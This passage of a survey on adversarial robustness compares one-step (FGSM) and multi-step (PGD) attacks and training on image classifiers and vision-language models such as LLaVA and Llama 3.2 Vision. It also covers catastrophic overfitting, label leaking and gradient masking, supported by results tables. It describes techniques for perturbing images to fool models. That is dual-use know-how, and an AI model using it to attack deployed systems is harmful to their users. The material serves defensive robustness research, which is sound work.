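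PGD training lowered the wide network's clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points and the simple network's by 13.3. Larger networks performed better under PGD training. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated boundary between classes that a robust classifier needs. On MNIST, their smallest networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training but gave every image the same label after PGD training. Training on FGSM examples took less computation but left both CIFAR-10 networks with 0% accuracy under PGD.

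### What steps and restarts add on MNIST

The main MNIST network had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. After standard training, its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM with ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. Madry and colleagues then trained the network on PGD examples made with 40 steps of size 0.01. FGSM lowered the accuracy of this network only from 98.8% to 95.6%. PGD lowered it further, by an amount that depended on the number of steps and restarts.

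| PGD steps | One run | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The strongest attack raised the error rate to 10.7%, compared with 4.4% under FGSM. Going from 40 to 100 steps in a single run lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and required 2.5 times as many gradient computations. Using 20 restarts of 40 steps lowered it by 2.8 points and required 20 times as many. Combining the two changes lowered it by 3.9 points, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, so some images must fail under either change alone.

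More steps help when a run hasn't finished increasing the loss. A pixel that is fully black or white can change by at most 0.3, and in only one direction, because PGD clips it to the valid range. Crossing that interval takes 30 steps of 0.01, so a pixel that starts at the wrong end has only ten steps to spare in a 40-step run. Each step in the wrong direction uses two of them, because another step has to reverse it. Restarts help when a run ends at a local maximum where the model still classifies the image correctly.

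Mądry and colleagues also tested other versions of PGD. One aimed for a particular wrong class and reduced accuracy to 92.7% after 40 steps, half a percentage point lower than standard PGD. Another used a loss from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which compares the network's scores for the correct and incorrect classes, and reduced accuracy to 94.0%.

The network's first layer may explain why it did so well. It used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. With a ReLU after it, such a filter ignores any pixel below a threshold brightness. An attacker can raise a blank pixel from 0 to 0.3, but if the threshold is above 0.3, the change doesn't reach the rest of the network. Thresholding suits digits on a blank background much better than colour photographs, which probably helps explain the far lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But thresholds weren't enough by themselves.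 When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

The MNIST network's accuracy also dropped sharply once ε rose slightly above the 0.3 used in training. No classifier can be robust at ε = 0.5 or more, because an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, and the classifier must then give them all the same label. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against a result by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM.

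### The loss surface and the "universal" adversary

Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. They took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each one until the loss stopped rising, on both standard and PGD-trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. The losses were much lower on the PGD-trained networks.

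The runs ended with similar losses but at different points, which were about as far apart as random points within the budget. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. An image therefore has many separate changes that do similar damage, and PGD needs to find only one.

Some of these changes even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, so a linear approximation there would have predicted a lower loss. FGSM can't find such changes because its step maximizes the inner product with that gradient within the budget.

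From these results, Madry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, meaning attacks that use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If no such attack finds much higher losses than PGD, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all of them. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher needs to resist only attackers with a feasible amount of computing time.

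The Carlini–Wagner results fit the conjecture. On the wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps of PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 45.8% after 20 steps of standard PGD. But both attacks used PGD, so the comparison tested only a narrow range of alternatives.

The 100,000 random starts also cannot rule out rare maxima with much higher loss. If one start in 100,000 led to such a maximum, the experiment would have had a 37% chance of missing it, and the search space for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Madry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist and argue only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

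PGD runs that reach similar losses can still produce different predictions, because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the result for an image that is close to being misclassified. On MNIST, 20 restarts changed the outcome for 2.8% of test images, or about 280. Later attacks found many defended models less robust than PGD had indicated.

### Step-by-step records on Fashion-MNIST

Mądry and colleagues mostly reported accuracy after the final step. Durgule recorded what happened at every step on three copies of a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST. One copy was trained in the ordinary way, and the other two were trained on an equal mix of clean and PGD losses. The table shows accuracy on the 10,000 test images before and after 20-step PGD with three restarts.

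| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Training with ε = 0.1 gave little protection against attacks at ε = 0.2. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar sharp drop in accuracy on MNIST. The network trained with ε = 0.2 was slightly more robust even at ε = 0.1, but its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

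Durgule recorded the attack step by step on 3,000 correctly classified images per network, using a single random start, and published the results for ε = 0.1. The first update moves each pixel by only 0.025, but it was enough to make the ordinary network misclassify most images. This update is one signed gradient step from a noisy starting point, so a one-step attack would probably have caused most of the errors too. But Durgule didn't run FGSM, and the records can't show how many images need the later steps.

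The network trained with ε = 0.1 failed on images at steps throughout the attack, while the network trained with ε = 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. Durgule considers the step at which an image fails more informative than the average loss, which was similar for the two PGD-trained networks throughout the attack. Their average losses after the last step were 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at ε = 0.2 differed by 60 percentage points.

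Most of this contrast comes from the choice of budgets. The loss curves are for ε = 0.1, where the two networks' accuracies differed by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are expected. The 60-point gap appeared at ε = 0.2. A fair test of whether the loss indicates robustness would compare curves and accuracies at the same ε.

Durgule's more general warning still holds, because an average loss doesn't determine the number of errors. Ten images with a loss of 0.4 each are all classified correctly, because a loss below 0.69 means the correct class has a probability above 50%. If nine images have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 3.1, the average is also 0.4, but the last image is misclassified because its correct class has a probability of only 4.5%.

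### Larger image classifiers

Recent measurements on larger networks without adversarial training mostly show the same large gap. Mithila (2026), in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, adapted a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to sort face photographs into five ethnicity categories. The network classified 81.48% of 4,741 validation images correctly. At ε = 0.1, FGSM lowered this to 17.09% and PGD to 2.00%. Both figures are well below the 42.5% that always choosing the largest category would have scored.

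Mithila's PGD took ten steps of 0.01. A pixel that started at its clean value could reach the edge of the budget only if every step went in the same direction. Even so, fewer than an eighth as many images were classified correctly under PGD as under FGSM. Mithila published precision, recall and F1 for each category on clean images but not on attacked ones.

In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on compressed images and ran FGSM and PGD on uncompressed ones for comparison. The models they tested included ViT-L/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

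| Network and images | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 15.78% | 0.00% |
| ViT-L/16, CIFAR-10 | 98.12% | 22.67% | 12.05% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.10% | 52.46% | 9.67% |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet | 78.83% | 48.21% | 6.30% |

On CIFAR-10, both attacks used ε = 0.06. On ImageNet, five-step PGD did far more damage than FGSM with a smaller stated budget (2/255, or about 0.008, against 0.01), but the stated budgets don't match the reported image quality. Evans and colleagues measured image quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the average change to an image grows. An ε of 0.01 can't push this ratio below 40 decibels, yet they report 14.26 for FGSM on ResNet-50, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.19 per pixel. Their PGD figure is also lower than its budget allows, though by much less. The ImageNet results therefore don't reliably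 measure the gap between the attacks at equal ε.

In the same study, the gap between FGSM and PGD depended on the budget. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 had 42.10% accuracy under FGSM and 28.50% under PGD at ε = 0.02, 22.80% and 0.04% at ε = 0.04, and 4.50% and 0% at ε = 0.08. The gap grew from 13.6 to 22.8 points and then shrank to 4.5, because accuracy under PGD was already near zero at ε = 0.04 while accuracy under FGSM kept falling. The exact budgets are doubtful here too, since Evans and colleagues give the same FGSM result for ε = 0.03 in one table and ε = 0.06 in another.

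Evans and colleagues also tested six adversarially trained CIFAR-100 models at ε = 8/255. Their accuracy was 0.9 to 7.3 points lower under PGD than under FGSM, a small gap, as it had been for the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues.

Near-equal results can also come from a weak test. John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, report only the lowest and highest accuracy over budgets from 0.001 to 0.5, and do not give the number or size of the PGD steps. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 23.02% to 48.22% under FGSM and from 23.20% to 49.39% under PGD. Clean accuracy was 92.44%, but accuracy under random noise never exceeded 51.15%, so something other than the attacks' use of gradients probably caused much of the drop.

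Their MNIST results show more clearly that PGD missed damaging changes. The accuracy of MobileNet, a small network, never fell below 69.62% under PGD, although FGSM lowered it to 10.22%. If the budgets are on the 0–1 scale, ε = 0.5 is enough to turn every image a uniform grey, and no classifier could then label more than about 11% of them correctly.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models give text answers to questions about images. An attacker can change the image in the same way as for a classifier, but the effect on the score is harder to interpret. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran PGD, but not FGSM, on two open models with 500 questions about photographs. At ε = 8/255, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 42.8% to 33.0% for Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama's developer, Meta, had reported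 75.2% on the full set of questions. Fox and colleagues attribute Llama's lower accuracy before the attack in their tests mainly to details such as prompt format.

These drops are much smaller than those of ordinary classifiers at similar budgets, but they don't establish that the models are robust. Llama's accuracy was 33.0% at ε = 8/255 and 37.4% at ε = 128/255. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so the strongest attack within it does at least as much damage. Either PGD missed more damaging changes or the difference is sampling error, which Fox and colleagues put at three to four points. LLaVA still scored 51.4% when PGD was free to replace the image entirely. The model can probably guess some answers without the picture, and the scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer or formed part of one.

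Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, ran both attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models. Each model answered questions from four datasets, both directly and after selecting and cropping a relevant part of the image. PGD was clearly stronger on TextCaps, a dataset of photographs containing text. LLaVA's direct answers there were 52% correct on clean images, 39% under FGSM and 19% under PGD, and the other three combinations of model and answering method had similar gaps.

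On SROIE, a set of scanned receipts, FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD in all four combinations of model and method. The difference was largest for the VisCoT model with cropping, which scored 34.8% on clean images, 12% under FGSM and 24% under PGD. Across all 16 combinations of dataset, model and method, accuracy was lower under PGD in nine and under FGSM in seven.

Small samples may account for some of these reversals. Every score on CUB, a set of bird photographs, is a multiple of two points, which suggests that the test had only about 50 questions. Xu and colleagues also set the strength of each attack separately, so the two attacks may not have had the same limit on changes to the image. Both attacks were designed to alter the output of the model's image encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model, instead of raising the loss on the correct answer. Extra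 steps can change the encoder's output more without making the answer any worse.

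## Networks trained on one-step examples that fail under many steps

The gap between FGSM and PGD is largest on networks trained on FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues trained both of their CIFAR-10 networks this way, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |

The wide network trained with FGSM has a gap of 95.1 percentage points between its accuracy under FGSM and under PGD, compared with 29.2 after standard training and 10.3 after PGD training. The FGSM attack even raised the network's accuracy by 4.8 points. The training loss did not reveal the problem, since the network's average loss on its FGSM training examples was 0.0056, close to the 0.0037 that standard training reached on clean images.

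### How an attack can raise accuracy

FGSM takes one step of fixed size, so a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to correctly classify the points where that step lands but misclassify points between them and the original input.

Let *t* be the fraction of the FGSM step taken so far, and suppose that the margin, which is positive when the network is right, changes along the way as

$$m(t) = c - 2t + 2.2t^2$$

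where *c* is the margin of the clean image. The margin falls at first, so the gradient gives FGSM the correct direction. After the full step, however, the margin is *c* + 0.2, higher than at the start. An image with *c* = 0.3 stays correctly classified. An image with *c* = −0.1, which the network gets wrong when clean, ends at 0.1 and becomes correct.

PGD with steps a quarter as long takes the first image to a margin of −0.06 after one step and −0.15 after two. The slope then reverses, so PGD alternates between these two points, and the network is wrong at both. Every point PGD reaches on the second image also has a negative margin. Over the two images, accuracy is 50% without an attack, 100% under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

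Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a similar pattern in a network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255. When they varied the FGSM step size in testing, accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network does well only at certain step sizes. The pattern is also a warning sign, because accuracy that rises with ε means the attack is missing damaging changes.

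### Label leaking

The FGSM formula includes the correct label, so the change to the image contains information about that label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that a network can learn to use this information, an effect the paper calls label leaking. They say a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

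Inception v3 networks were trained on ImageNet with two one-step attacks, FGSM and the one-step least-likely-class attack. The second attack takes one signed step that lowers the loss for the class the network considers least likely for the clean image, so it never uses the true label. The table gives accuracy when training and testing used the same attack, with ε on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
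|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One-step least-likely-class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Accuracy under attack exceeded clean accuracy only with FGSM, presumably because iterative attacks make more varied changes that are harder to recognise. This effect, called label leaking, had gone unnoticed on MNIST because it was rare there. The adversarially trained MNIST classifier from the original FGSM paper leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000, far fewer than the errors FGSM caused.

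Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing robustness with FGSM or any other attack that uses the true label, and suggest using the network's own prediction instead. This removes the spurious gain, but it can't reveal a weakness to PGD. When the network classifies a clean image correctly, its prediction is the true label, so both versions of FGSM make the same change. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM images, so it must have classified at least 85.4% of images correctly both before and after the attack. Its accuracy under FGSM with predicted labels would therefore be at least 85.4%, even though its accuracy under PGD was 0%.

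### The iterative least-likely-class attack

For their main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step least-likely-class examples, which avoid label leaking. Half of each batch of 32 images was adversarial. They drew ε at random between 0 and 16 for each image, because training with a fixed ε had made networks robust only at that value.

They then tested the network with a multi-step version of the same attack. With *y*_LL for the class that the network considers least likely for the clean image, each step of the iterative least-likely-class attack is

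$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y_{LL})\big)\Big)$$

The minus sign lowers the loss for that class, which makes the network more likely to choose it. The attack takes 20 steps at ε = 16, with the same projection, clean starting point and step size as the basic iterative method, the forerunner of PGD. The table shows accuracy under this attack. Without an attack, both networks classified about 78% of images correctly.

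| Attack | Standard training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely-class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |

One-step training raised accuracy by 44 percentage points under the one-step attack but by less than one point under the iterative version of that attack. Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the standard one. Label leaking can't explain this failure, because the network had never trained on examples made with true labels. Varying ε in training didn't prevent the failure.

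Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative examples but saw no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues later succeeded with PGD training, though on smaller images.

### Catastrophic overfitting

An FGSM-trained network often becomes robust to PGD and then loses that robustness, sometimes within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this collapse catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*.

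Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded catastrophic overfitting in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three training runs. Accuracy under ten-step PGD, measured once per epoch, fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan also saved the weights every 100 batches, and most of the fall happened between two of these checkpoints.

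| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Once the two directions became perpendicular, FGSM examples did little harm, so the network was in effect training on clean images. This explains the rise in clean accuracy.

A short PGD attack also fails to reveal the collapse. Under three steps of 2/255, accuracy appeared to rise to 86%. Those steps can change a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the budget, but Pan attributes the result mainly to gradient masking, in which an attack that follows the gradients misses damaging changes that still exist.

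The loss on FGSM examples barely changes when a network loses its robustness, so further training by gradient descent on that loss does almost nothing to restore it. Pan compared the current weights of a network that had lost its robustness with a running average of its recent weights, which had stayed robust. Along a straight line from the average to the current weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value.

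*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that a network learns to give whenever a certain pattern appears in its input. The one-step perturbation acts as that pattern. This explanation fits well with label leaking, since both involve recognising how the attack altered the image.

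### The jump in curvature

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, connected the collapse to the shape of the loss around each image. They measured how much the gradient changes between a clean image and its FGSM version:

$$R = \big\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x + \varepsilon g, y) - \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big\|_2$$

Here *g* is the sign of the gradient at the clean image. *R* is zero if the loss is linear between the two points, and a large *R* means the loss curves strongly. When Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10, *R* rose sharply as accuracy under PGD fell. *R* stayed small during PGD training.

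A coincidence in time doesn't show that curvature causes the collapse. In a more informative experiment, Huang and colleagues added a multiple of *R* to the training loss to discourage curvature. The table compares the resulting network with networks trained on FGSM and PGD examples without this penalty, all with ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.9% | 90.8% | 9.1% |
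| FGSM with curvature penalty | 78.9% | 51.0% | 45.8% |
| PGD | 74.6% | 50.6% | 44.4% |

The penalty prevented the collapse and brought accuracy under FGSM back below clean accuracy. This is good evidence that curvature along the FGSM direction helps cause the failure. Training for 50 epochs took 106 minutes, about half as long as PGD training with 20 steps.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) proposed a similar penalty called GradAlign. It penalises low cosine similarity between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point inside the budget. Both penalties slow training because they require computing additional gradients.

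Teymourian and colleagues found a way to monitor the gradients with less computation. One-step training already computes one gradient to make each adversarial example and another to update the weights, so comparing their directions adds almost no work. In a CIFAR-10 run, the similarity between the two directions began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Pan saw a longer warning period of 200 to 300 batches by comparing the FGSM and PGD directions. Teymourian and colleagues' training method, SORA, uses its gradients to shorten the attack step when the loss curves more.

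### Random starts and step sizes

Wong and colleagues used a simpler remedy. They started each one-step attack from a random point inside the budget, took a step of size α and clipped the result to stay within it. They tested the CIFAR-10 networks trained this way against 50-step PGD with ten restarts at ε = 8/255.

| Start in training | α | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
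| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

PGD training with seven steps gave a higher accuracy under attack, 50.69%, but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

Both settings that failed move every pixel by exactly ε. FGSM from the clean image does this in its single step. A step of 2ε from a random start does it after clipping, because the step always carries a pixel to or beyond the edge of its interval. Wong and colleagues proposed that the network overfits to this restricted set of changes, and that shorter steps from random starts help by making the examples more diverse.

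Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the diversity explanation with a modified form of PGD training, which gave 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for the standard form. They concluded that diversity isn't crucial. In their view, random starts help by shortening the total change, which makes the linear approximation behind the one-step attack more accurate. With a random start, the change has about 82% of the L2 length of an FGSM change when α = ε, 89% when α = 1.25ε and 100% when α = 2ε. This matches the pattern in the results of Wong and colleagues.

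Length can't be the whole explanation, however. N-FGSM, another one-step method, adds stronger noise and doesn't clip the result. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *Avoiding catastrophic overfitting in fast adversarial training with adaptive similarity step size* that it can move a pixel by as much as 24/255 when ε = 8/255. Yet in their CIFAR-10 tests, a ResNet-18 trained with N-FGSM had 47.13% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

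A random start may only delay catastrophic overfitting. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that it delayed the onset on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also report that a random start fails at larger ε. A short training run at a moderate ε can therefore make the method look more reliable than it is.

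Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that random starts work by helping the network recover after a collapse begins. To test this, they replaced the random start with a few batches of PGD training whenever the network began to overfit. The network lost and regained its robustness several times but was robust at the end, whereas ordinary training with random starts failed after about 15,000 batches.

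The best step size can be close to one that fails. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the step for each image according to how closely the random noise matched the gradient's direction. Raising the standard step from 7/255 to 10/255 increased accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.90% to 48.53%. At 12/255, accuracy under the same attack fell to 0.01%, while clean accuracy rose slightly to 82.35%. Longer steps make stronger training examples, so lengthening the step to improve robustness also brings the method closer to failure.

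### How one-step and multi-step training compare now

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods, nearly all one-step, under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 three times with each method, for 100 epochs each time. The table gives average accuracy at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is usually stronger than plain PGD. NuAT is a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images.

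| Training | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
| PGD | 44.33% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM training scored 37.28% instead of nearly 0% because Pan and Yao kept the weights that did best against ten-step PGD on a separate set of images. If a network collapses during training, this selects weights from before the collapse. Wong and colleagues had also found that stopping FGSM training early preserved 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but accuracy on clean images was only 71.14% because the network had trained for less time.

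Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The comparison depends on weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average from training. The one-step methods used it, so the fairer comparison is with PGD that also uses it. On CIFAR-10, PGD with weight averaging scored slightly higher than all the one-step methods, but it beat NuAT by only 0.39 points, and NuAT took less than half the training time.

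Some methods also vary greatly from run to run. ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 50.74% under ten-step PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give these AutoAttack figures, so the average probably includes one failed network.

A method that works on CIFAR-10 may not work on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for PGD training with weight averaging. Teymourian and colleagues tested several methods on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.42% for FGSM training, 1.90% for N-FGSM and 35.54% for SORA. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same three methods reached 0.00%, 15.52% and 18.56%.

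The newest remedy changes the weights instead of the attack. Pan trained networks with a one-step method related to NuAT and checked their accuracy under ten-step PGD after every epoch. Whenever accuracy fell more than eight points below its previous best, Pan replaced the weights with their running average. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without these resets and none of four collapsed with them. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with resets was 50.45%, almost the same as for PGD training with weight averaging, and training took about half as long. On CIFAR-100, Pan's method scored 27.15%, slightly above PGD training, but accuracy never fell far enough to trigger a reset.

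Four successful runs are weak evidence that the problem is solved, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. In one run, raising the threshold from eight points to ten delayed the reset by an epoch and reduced final accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.61% to 7.94%. The method doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually loses its robustness too.

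### Cases where one-step training works

One-step training can succeed without these remedies when the budget is small or the task is easy. In MNIST experiments by Huang and colleagues, a network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.1 had 97.1% accuracy under PGD at the same budget, compared with 97.4% for a PGD-trained network. Mądry and colleagues also considered FGSM a reasonable attack for training at small ε.

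Training on one-step examples can also work on harder tasks if the network starts out robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took two vision transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, that others had already adversarially trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned both (continued training them) on five smaller image datasets, using either plain FGSM or seven-step PGD. They tested four ways of fine-tuning, from updating all the weights to updating only the final layer.

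At ε = 8/255, Swin's accuracy under ten-step PGD was on average 1.39 percentage points lower after FGSM training than after PGD training, and ViT's was 1.85 points lower. Both models had clean accuracy more than one point higher after FGSM training. At ε = 4/255, Swin's accuracy under attack was only 0.39 points lower on average. FGSM training took about a quarter as long as PGD training.

These averages use the highest accuracy under PGD reached during training, so they would not show a later collapse, but Zhao and Bagchi report that none occurred at these two budgets. They also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. At ε = 8/255, FGSM-trained networks averaged 25.9% accuracy on dog photographs and 41.1% on flowers, compared with 26.4% and 41.5% for PGD-trained networks. The small gap is therefore unlikely to come from a weak test.

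Robust starting weights probably explain much of this stability. A ResNet-50 that Zhao and Bagchi trained from scratch on FGSM examples at ε = 8/255 ended with almost no accuracy under PGD. That network also has a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

PGD training regained its advantage at larger budgets. When Zhao and Bagchi updated all of Swin's weights on Caltech256, a set of everyday object photographs, FGSM training gave 0.3 points less robustness than PGD training at ε = 8/255, 3.2 less at 12/255 and 10.0 less at 16/255, where catastrophic overfitting was a clear problem. Updating only the final layer prevented a collapse even at ε = 32/255, perhaps because training couldn't alter the robust features the network had already learned, but PGD training was still 5.9 points better at that budget. The changes made by FGSM and PGD pointed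 in increasingly different directions as ε grew, and FGSM raised the loss by less than PGD did. One-step training can therefore fall behind at large budgets because its examples are weaker, even when the network never collapses.

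## Robust models re-tested with stronger attacks than PGD

Accuracy under PGD can be higher than accuracy under the worst change within the budget, and the size of the gap depends on the model and the kind of budget. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the gap was small for L∞ changes and large for L2 changes.

### The MNIST network under L2 attacks

Mądry and colleagues trained this network to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they limited PGD by L2 distance instead, it found almost no adversarial examples, even at ε = 4.5. They first presented this as significant resistance to L2 changes, but withdrew that interpretation in a later revision of the paper, partly because changes of this size can change which digit a person sees, so the network is unlikely to be that robust.

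In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues ran a wide range of attacks on the same network and on an ordinary one. The table gives accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5, then the median size of the smallest change that caused an error.

| Attack | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method, L2 version | 13%, 1.1 | 88%, 4.8 |
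| Boundary Attack | 21%, 1.2 | 37%, 1.4 |
| Best of all L2 attacks for each image | 8%, 1.1 | 35%, 1.4 |

The Boundary Attack is a decision-based attack, meaning it uses only the label the model predicts. It starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping it misclassified. Because the attack needs no gradients, it falls outside the conjecture that PGD is as strong as any first-order attack, but it still shows that PGD was far from the worst case.

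Schott and colleagues concluded that the L2 changes needed to fool the network are as small as for undefended networks, while Mądry and colleagues maintain that it is still more robust than a standard one. The network's median distance is close to the standard network's (1.4 against 1.1), which supports Schott and colleagues, but its accuracy is much higher (35% against 8%), which supports Mądry and colleagues. Accuracy falls steeply at budgets near 1.5, so a small difference in distance produces a large difference in accuracy.

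Running an iterative attack for longer can also expose some of the weakness. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) shows a handwritten 0 that the PGD-trained network labelled as a 5 after an attack altered the image. The change had an L2 norm of 4.4 after 1,000 iterations but only 2.1 after 10,000. Mądry and colleagues had used 100 steps in their L2 test.

### Why the gradient misled PGD

The likely cause is the brightness threshold in the network's first layer. If the threshold is 0.4, slightly brightening a blank pixel from 0 does not affect later layers, so the gradient for that pixel is exactly zero.

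Under an L∞ budget of 0.3, this zero is accurate. An L2 budget of 1.5 lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels, for example by raising nine blank ones by 0.5 each. All nine would then cross the threshold, but the attacker cannot tell this from the gradient beforehand. A random start hardly helps, since a random change with an L2 norm of 1.5, spread over 784 pixels, moves a typical pixel by only about 0.05.

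Attacks on single pixels fit this explanation. When Schott and colleagues allowed changes of any size to at most 12 pixels, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 0%, compared with 19% for the ordinary network. Under the L∞ budget used in training, however, the PGD-trained network kept 88% accuracy against all their attacks combined, close to the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues had measured with their strongest attack.

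### Gradient masking and its warning signs

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design causes gradient masking, which hides damaging changes from attacks. They described three forms of masking and a way to get around each.

| Form | Cause | Remedy for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | An operation such as rounding has no usable derivative | Run the model as usual, but compute the gradient through a smooth approximation of that operation |
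| Stochastic gradients | The model or its input changes at random on every run | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A very long chain of computations makes the gradient tiny or huge | Express the input through other variables, so that the gradient bypasses the chain |

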